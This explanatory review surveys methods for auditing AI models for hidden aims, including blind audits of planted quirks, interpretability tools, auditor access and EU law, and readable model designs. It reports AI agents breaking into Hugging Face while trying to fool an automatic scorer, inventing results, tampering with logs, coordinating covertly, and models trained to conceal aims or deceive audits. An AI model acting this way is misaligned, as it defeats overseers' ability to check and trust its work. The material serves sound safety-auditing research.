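Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

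Assisted text completion did best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time with either kind of concealment training. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when it continues raw text. An auditor can then read the aim in the leaked training material. A developer who gives a model a preference by accident won't have written any such documents.

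The five white-box tools helped in only one of the four training conditions. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate went from 33.5% to 34.4%. With the stronger concealment training, agents that had white-box tools did 3 to 4 points worse than agents that only chatted.

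### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the audits show several ways it arises.

The agent never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often used opening words the target would probably have produced anyway.

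In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Petri's conversations helped it notice when models gave in to users who were wrong. It noticed this in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 when it only chatted. But it also missed behaviours it would have found without Petri. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits with Petri's records and in 60 without them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions themselves. Steering for honesty was more harmful, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

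The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Reading activations did help in some audits. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also succeeded in 15 with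 assisted prefilling and 15 with assisted text completion, neither of which uses activations.

A more capable agent might narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Using human auditors doesn't necessarily close it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 human auditors with AI assistance could barely tell whether a human expert had sabotaged a piece of research (AUROC 0.59). Because the hidden intention was a person's, the trial is better evidence about reading intent from a record of work than about finding a model's own aims.

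### How realistic are planted aims?

These success rates would mean more if planted aims resembled the ones that arise in ordinary training. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that they do, though one suggests the rates overstate how well audits work and the other suggests they understate it.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. A tool that detects the quirk itself, rather than traces of the training, should then do about equally well on all seven versions. In most cases the results differed substantially across the versions.

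One method mixed the quirk into the original developers' preference training, which is closer to how an unintended preference might arise. The resulting quirks were often harder to read than those from the usual method, which trains a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Quirks were generally much harder to read when the researchers trained a new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. The main tests also compared each model's activations with those of the model before it had the quirk, and an outside auditor may not have that earlier version. Tests with the usual planted aims may therefore make tools look better than they are.

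Planting can also make a tool look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car based on its attributes. This is close to the flat example, since the auditor has to recover how the system weighs the attributes. The training had damaged the models. They scored 85.7% of the original model's score on conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. One released model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons when the auditor asked for them.

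Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into words, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that had recovered the most general ability. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. An investigating agent again tended to have more success with the less damaged models.

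An auditor therefore can't turn the 58% for assisted text completion into a detection rate for naturally occurring aims. It isn't clear whether the figure overestimates or underestimates that rate.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour that they had not planted. They had an AI agent search models' responses to real users' prompts for such behaviour, then edit the prompt and rerun the model to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. In another case, a model covertly helped an employee get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the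 model to be direct, honest and bold.

These experiments gave the researchers thousands of edits with known effects. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and one proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some tests Opus could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two main target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and after a night of automated search for better prompts and tool settings.

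The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's sentences explicitly stated this link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to infer the link from hints, some of which were misleading.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as desserts in a conversation about tax, so the auditor only has to look for something that isn't in the prompt. In the cases the researchers studied, the cause was part of the prompt, so an auditor would expect to find it in the activations anyway.

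Defenders of the tools sometimes reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which the auditor can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and in each one Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The audits of the model sceptical about AI regulation support the defenders better, because the agent rarely thought of the right hypothesis without a tool, although that behaviour was planted.

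The negative result also has limits. The researchers didn't allow steering or other changes to the activations, because these would have come too close to running the experiment. They also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. An aim that persists across conversations would have no cause in the prompt, so it might stand out more in the activations, as a planted quirk does.

The prompt edits worked well and cost only about $1 to $2 per investigation. But an auditor needs a surprising behaviour to start from, and a rare bonus for one agency's flats might never produce one.

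None of these audits was run on a model that was trying to defeat it. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that both black-box and white-box audit techniques could fail when researchers set the model to deceive the audit.

### What developers report about deployed systems

Developers publish evidence about their models' aims in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. The evidence in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra came largely from behavioural tests and from monitors that read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, but the UK AI Security Institute ran the one that checked whether Astra stayed within the limits of its task.

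Anthropic has also used evidence from activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) it applies interpretability tools to questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model recognised that it was in a test without saying so, or whether it was reasoning about how a grader would score it. Nobody has an independent answer to compare the readings with, and the cards include caveats with most examples about how far to trust them.

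Those caveats seem right. Similar tools have failed to explain behaviour with known causes, which doesn't prove that they fail on these questions but removes one reason for confidence. A reading is more persuasive when an intervention supports it, as in the simulated blackmail scenario.

Outside organisations have mostly examined what deployed systems do. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Unlike a planted quirk, these incidents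 show that the behaviour occurs in real use, but they don't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Inferring a motive from the records

METR had a chance to ask that question about one serious case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

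Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could read the agents' messages to each other and at least some of their chains of thought. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out.

The investigators concluded that many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and tried to get the automatic scorer to accept false solutions instead of looking for real ones. The attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into how the scorer worked. The early explanation had been that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test problems. An auditor who knew only that they had broken into a company that held test material could easily have concluded the same, so the written records added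 information about the agents' aims that their behaviour alone did not show.

Even so, the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and the records of 30 sampled agents show that nine had received work that traced back to it. An agent that received such work may have been trying to beat the scorer, or may just have been doing what another agent asked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's chain of thought: "We should obey collective".

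The investigators said they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because there was too much text for three people to read in the time available. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but were "not confident" that they would have. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. If the agents gave a flattering or mistaken account of their motives, the analysis may have reported it as true.

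The records were not entirely reliable. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the report that the agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed. Anyone who trusts the remaining transcripts is assuming that the investigators recognised all the false ones.

The investigation was also limited in scope. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted it to the week of the attack, although the investigators' report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when, according to Shivam, agents had already begun leaving notes for each other during training runs. Those runs might show whether training had rewarded the agents for working together or for getting around scorers, and therefore where the motive came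 from.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for investigations that trace such motives back to their causes in training. As The Decoder describes the proposal, independent researchers would lead or review the work, and would be able to analyse the training data and run the models involved. Running the models matters because the July records cover only tasks that the agents believed were impossible, so they can't show whether the agents tried to fool the scorer because of that belief or because they preferred it to solving the problem. Investigators could give the same models problems that they can solve honestly. If the agents then stopped trying to fool the scorer, the belief would look like an important cause. If they carried on, the investigators would have to consider that the agents preferred fooling the scorer.

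## What can human auditors see and understand in practice?

Most outside auditors see much less than METR's investigators did at OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation, and the developer decided what they did receive. Auditors with better access still have to interpret the evidence, which can be difficult even when a model is simple.

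### What each level of access can show

*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes seven levels of auditor access, which range from only checklists about how the developer built the model to nearly everything the development team has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places grey-box access between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives the auditor partial information, such as the probabilities of possible answers or some of the activations. The paper also defines outside-the-box access to training data, source code, internal documents and the developer's own test results.

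| What the auditor has | What it can show about a choice between flats |
|---|---|
| Checklists and documents about the process | What the developer intended the system to weigh |
| Queries and answers | Exchange rates in the cases tried, and the effect of changing one detail |
| Probabilities of the answers | How close each choice was, from far fewer queries |
| Activations | Which considerations the model represents and, if the auditor can alter them, which affect the choice |
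| Weights and gradients | How parts of the network combine considerations, and where to search for unusual behaviour |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Where a preference may have come from |

Auditors can save a lot of work if they can see the model's probabilities, because even 100 recorded choices give only a rough estimate of how often it picks flat A. The probability of the letter "A" gives them that figure in one query, or in two if the order of the flats needs swapping. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability depends on what it wrote, so the auditor still has to repeat the query.

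Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still can't tell from them whether graders saw the chain of thought during training, which affects how much to trust the chain of thought.

The term "grey-box" can also cause confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access an organisation has when it runs another company's model. A housing association in that position would have the system prompt, the logs, the documents the system retrieved and a record of its actions, but no weights or training data. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had instead of labelling the access white-, grey- or black-box.

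### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't rigorously evaluate an AI system if they can only query it and see its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss rare failures, such as one that occurs only when 20 conditions are met at once. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks some of the model's answers, an auditor who sees only the final output may mistake the filter's effect for the model's own behavior. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

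With white-box access, an auditor can search more systematically by using gradients, which show how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed models. An auditor could search the same way for listings that trigger a hidden bonus. This is harder with text than with images because words can't change by tiny amounts, and a bonus that switches on abruptly may not produce a useful gradient.

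White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures, so auditors can use fine-tuning to find abilities that earlier training had only suppressed.

Another example concerns a model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor may catch the model doing this in conversation, but can't establish from any number of conversations that it never will. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. But a different classifier may find information that the first one missed. The test also helps only when the model lacks the information, and a system that reads the letting agency's name will probably represent it somewhere.

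*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Querying a system provides concrete evidence about it, works whatever its design, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong for models that may recognise a test and behave differently. The rest of the argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because queries can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

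Deeper access doesn't guarantee better results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' blind audits, white-box tools helped in only one of four training conditions. Casper and colleagues' more modest recommendation, that auditors should always disclose their access and methods, still applies, because readers can't tell how much to trust a report of "no hidden preference" without knowing whether the auditor asked fifty questions or inspected the network.

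### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or the methods behind it, which could expose trade secrets and let others misuse the model. While lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, Google also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code describes how to train and run a network but not what the network has learned, so the claim has some merit for source code and much less for weights and activations.

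An auditor can analyse a model's weights without having a copy of them. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the analyses the auditor requests, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor could first develop these analyses on a mock version of the model.

Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. Returning a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. But an auditor who knows a unit's activation and the product of that activation and a weight can divide the product by the activation to recover the weight. With enough such results, the auditor could rebuild the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a request and have the dispute adjudicated. They consider designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

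Alternatively, auditors can work on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors visiting nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers legal precedents, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit employees.

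These measures could make leaks much less likely, but they don't give developers a reason to invite scrutiny. Casper and colleagues say that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive. Partial exceptions include the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 4, who have published some of the details.

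### What European law lets auditors see

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider is complying with the AI Act when the information already gathered isn't sufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined.

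The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is using the model. The Commission may ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and may require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do. Without those logs, it is harder for a provider to prepare the model for particular tests.

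These powers let experts examine how a model weighs information. For example, an expert could alter the model's representation of a letting agency during a decision and see whether the choice changes. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the experts must keep business secrets confidential. A tenant or a housing association can't use these powers to inspect a model.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its performance and limitations. These duties mainly concern documents and outputs, and don't give the deployer a right to inspect the network. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters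 Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 86 comes closer to showing how a single case was weighed. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the deployer may not know how the model reached its output. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) points out that dividing responsibility between provider and deployer itself creates black boxes. If the deployer asks the model for its reasons, the explanation will have all the weaknesses of a self-report.

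### Does seeing the weights help people?

Even a complete and accurate explanation can mislead people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, much like the hand-written flat rule, and used either two or eight features. Some participants could see its weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its estimates. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same estimates, so the experiments mostly isolated the effect of how the model was displayed.

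In the first experiment, participants had to guess each of the model's estimates before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed most accurately. Judging from the test statistics, their advantage over the other groups was large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But when they gave their own estimates for ordinary apartments afterwards, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

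Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected its overestimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms less than people who couldn't. The model had added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. The difference between the two groups was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used prices closer to the US average.

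Two changes to the procedure made the difference disappear. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, participants who saw the weights again did worse, by about 0.4 standard deviations, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

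Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the display distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model guessed its inflated estimate accurately, and they may also have anchored on that guess. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for such guesses.

More complete displays can be more distracting. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates for ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments. Eight weights is also a small number compared with the 751 non-zero terms behind one bicycle rental prediction.

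Auditors can still use a model's weights to decide what to test, much as the researchers did. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and noticing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The participants, by contrast, judged one apartment after another with the weights in front of them. They were also members of the public using one simple model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional auditors.

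### Following an agent step by step

An AI agent may make dozens of decisions before anyone sees the result. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells involved and a short explanation, and the user can ask questions or change the step.

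Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which did all the work at once and then summarised it. Afterwards they explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted an average of 4.38 relevant points in the explanations of Pista's work and 2.94 in those of the ordinary agent's work (p = 0.015).

The evidence that participants caught more mistakes is weaker. Sessions averaged 2.12 issues found with Pista and 1.75 without it, but the researchers report no significance test, and the count includes issues that the tool detected. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it. Several also said they trusted Pista more, and one felt less need to check its work thoroughly. That extra trust could do harm, since nearly half the requirements were unmet.

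A Pista user can check the agent's formula directly, because the formula shown is the one that produces the numbers in the spreadsheet. Auditors of language models usually lack this advantage. The agent's stated reason for choosing the formula is much harder to verify.

Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier work that helps explain when such displays are useful. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people rely on AI too much when checking its output seems to take more effort than it is worth, and that explanations help if they make checking easier. Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces that force people to think reduce this overreliance, but people prefer less demanding interfaces even though they perform worse with them. An auditor's satisfaction with a tool is therefore poor evidence that it works.

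### When an AI reads the evidence

Sometimes there is too much evidence for anyone to read, as METR's investigators found. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack at one a minute would take a person almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

An AI assistant can save most of that time, but the auditor then has to trust that its summary is accurate and that it has judged correctly what matters. An assistant may repeat an agent's own account too readily, as Wijk said of the analysis in that investigation. It may also share the audited system's weaknesses. In Pista, the same Gemini model wrote the formulas and explained them, so one misunderstanding could affect both. Sabouri and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

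If every claim in the assistant's summary links to the original passage, the auditor can check whether the passages support the important claims. This doesn't reveal what the assistant left out, but the auditor can estimate that by reading a random sample of the messages. If a sample of 300 contains none that the assistant should have reported but didn't, the auditor can be 95% confident that such omissions make up less than 1% of the total. That could still be almost 700 of the 70,000 messages, and any one of them might contain the best evidence of a motive.

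Auditors could test the assistant more directly by planting known evidence in the records before it reads them, or by comparing its findings with those of an assistant from another developer. Either test could expose an unreliable assistant, but planted evidence may be easier to spot than real evidence, and both assistants may miss the same message.

### Looking beyond the model

Even a perfect account of the model can miss the cause of a decision, because a deployed system also includes databases, tools, an interface and the people who act on its output. In the version of the flat rule that gives the landlord's rating half weight, flat B wins by 61 to 60.6. If the search tool that collects the reviews misses the former tenant's rating of 3, only the landlord's 9 and the noise map's 3 remain, so flat A's estimate for quiet rises from 4.2 to 5. Flat A then wins with a score of 63, but an auditor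 who examined only the rule would find nothing wrong with it.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on audits that look for problems of this kind. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 in which the connections between parts of a system were central. Some of these audits examined connections within one AI system, such as that between the reviews and the model. Others examined how a system fits into its surroundings, for example whether social workers change their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's. A few examined AI systems working together, such as one model summarising records for another.

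About two thirds of the documents in the review proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Some, including an audit of software for classifying skin cancer, measured only the model but drew conclusions about the whole system. The literature search ended in November 2024, so the review has little information on the agents that have become common since then.

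Limited access also hampered these audits. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, and only a quarter discussed the involvement of outside vendors. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, its dependence on outside suppliers for data and models restricted what it and its auditors could examine. General-purpose models make this problem more common, because the developer may never see the customer's database and the customer may be unable to inspect the network.

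A map of the system can help the two sides combine what they know. Brännström and colleagues used one to assess a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. Their method records each piece of information and each step, by a person or a program, that turns one piece into another. For the flats, the map would run from the reviews through the search tool to the estimate of quiet, then to the scores and the final choice. An auditor could follow it backwards from the wrong choice to the missing review.

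The map doesn't show how a language model weighs its inputs, because the whole model may appear as a single step. It also can't contain loops, although Davis and colleagues found that feedback is common once a system is in use. If tenants' complaints about one decision become evidence for the next, the auditor must draw the later decision separately on the map. However, the auditor needs only the search tool's records to find the missing review, and the housing association may already have them.

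## Can systems be built so that their weighing is visible?

A map of a recruitment or housing system shows a language model as a single step, without showing how it weighs its inputs. A developer could replace that step with a model that people can read. The hand-written rule for scoring flats is one example, but it gives every mark for light the same value, and real preferences are seldom that regular. Researchers have therefore looked for models that learn from data, as neural networks do, but still show how they combine their inputs.

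### Models that are their own display

A generalized additive model learns one curve for each input and adds up their heights. It can also include heatmaps for chosen pairs of inputs:

g(prediction) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and fᵢⱼ is the heatmap for inputs i and j. The function g depends on the task. It leaves a predicted price unchanged, and for a yes-or-no prediction it converts the probability into log-odds. For the flats, raising light from 2 to 5 might add 15 points, while raising it from 7 to 10 might add only 2.

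Curves and heatmaps can show the whole of an additive model whose terms each use one or two inputs, so an auditor who has them all could work out any decision by hand. The same plots of a black box leave out its interactions among three or more inputs.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) gives a small example in which a model with three heatmaps predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first heatmap raises the score for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third adds a little for women with no spouse or siblings on board. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the heatmaps contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, nearly all of it from the second heatmap, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

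With a model like this, an auditor can rule out some hidden aims completely. The letting agency's bonus in near-ties depends on eight variables, and a model with only curves and heatmaps has no term that can represent it. At most, the model could give the agency a general bonus, which would show in the agency's curve. Even if the developer added the gap between the two totals as an input, a heatmap would show the near-tie bonus. The auditor still has to check what the inputs mean, since a phone number can identify an agency as well as its name.

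### What additive models cost in accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claimed that interpretable models aren't generally less accurate than black boxes, and that most methods perform similarly on tabular data. Koike's results partly support this. He compared several methods on six datasets, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. The black boxes were a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up larger trees. The table gives the typical error on the three datasets with a numerical target (lower is better).

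| | House prices | Bicycle rentals | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 |
| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 |
| EBM, curves and heatmaps | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 |
| Better of the two black boxes | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 |

With heatmaps, the EBM matched the black boxes on house prices and closed about 85% of the gap on bicycle rentals. On the other three datasets, which had yes-or-no answers, it did at least as well as both black boxes. Koike used default settings for most methods, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

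The EBM is a fair representative of readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the EBM was among the best at predicting numbers, though no method consistently led at classification.

A larger comparison with black boxes is less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on 51 datasets with the Elo system from chess. The EBM scored 1,292 and RealMLP, a neural network, scored 1,569, which means the network should do better on about 83% of datasets.

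The best black boxes have improved since then. On the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), tuned XGBoost had an Elo rating of 1,359, while TabFM, a network pretrained for tables in general, had 1,781. Elo counts wins but ignores their margins, so a method with a low rating can have lost often but narrowly. Measured by margin, XGBoost was on average 17.8% behind the best method for each dataset, and TabFM was 6.6% behind. A developer who chooses an additive model because it matches XGBoost may therefore still give up some accuracy.

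According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose the most performance where interactions among many variables dominate. Enouen and Liu compare a black box with an additive model to check whether one-variable scores can be trusted. A developer can use the same comparison to judge whether the additive model could replace the black box.

For photographs of birds, making the weighing visible greatly reduced accuracy. The additive model identified the species correctly about half as often as the neural network did. On the easier task of naming one of 37 bird families, the network was right 81.8% of the time and the additive model 53.7%, or 66.8% when it could combine patches in three-by-three blocks. Enouen and Liu describe the gap as extremely large for practical language tasks as well.

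### Complete displays can still be hard to use

By default, an EBM can have five heatmaps per input, so the bicycle model, with 13 inputs, can have 65 heatmaps as well as 13 curves. Koike objects that the shapes are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. Each heatmap in his own design contains a single smooth hill or valley, and training determines which pairs of inputs get heatmaps. With 15 heatmaps, his model's error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, worse than the full EBM's 49.4 but much better than the 99.8 from curves alone. Adding heatmaps generally makes the model more accurate and gives the auditor more to inspect. Koike argues from the plots that his models are easier to understand, but he didn't test this on people.

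The curves can also depend on how the developer trained the model. If large flats are nearly always expensive, one training method may attribute most of the effect to size and another to rent, even though the resulting models make almost the same predictions. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that different algorithms for fitting additive models produced different insights. Even within one model, a developer can move part of light's effect from its curve into a heatmap of light and rent without changing any prediction. Enouen and Liu describe a training method that removes this ambiguity automatically by separating the effects of single inputs from those of pairs.

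The first kind of ambiguity is only a limited problem for an audit, because the curves still show exactly what the deployed system does with size and rent. But they are poor evidence about which of the two matters to tenants, and the auditor should expect them to change when the developer retrains the system.

### Deciding through named concepts

A photograph has no data column for a feature such as light, and an auditor would learn nothing from a curve for every pixel. A concept bottleneck model creates the missing columns. Its first part converts a listing's photos and text into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "bright", "quiet" and "damp". Its second part, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, makes the decision from those scores alone.

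This design comes close to separating information fusion from the value system. The first part estimates the facts and the second sets how much each fact counts. If the score for "quiet" is wrong, an auditor can correct it, rerun the second part and see whether the decision changes.

The separation fails if a score carries information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the first part gives bright flats a score of 0.90, but 0.91 if the photos have the favoured agency's watermark. Anyone reading the scores would take both to mean "bright". A flexible second part can treat 0.91 very differently from 0.90, and so use the brightness score to favour the agency. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens any signal that improves the final prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*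 (2025) gives an example in which a model gets better at classifying people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept contains extra information about another.

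Leakage doesn't make the model less accurate, so ordinary tests won't reveal it. One sign of leakage is that the model is more accurate than the true concepts allow. If the best possible decision from those concepts would be right 80% of the time and the model is right 88% of the time, the other 8 points must come from other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus. It adds that correcting a leaky model's scores can make its decisions less accurate, because the correction removes the hidden signal. For example, when an auditor changes a brightness score from 0.91 to its true value of 1, the score no longer carries information about the watermark.

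*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four designs, with one training run each. The basic design scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) suggests that models of the second type rely heavily on leakage for their accuracy. A design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts had the lowest score, 0.002. Its concept scores show little leakage, but they don't determine its answer, so an auditor should check how a model reaches its answer as well as its leakage score.

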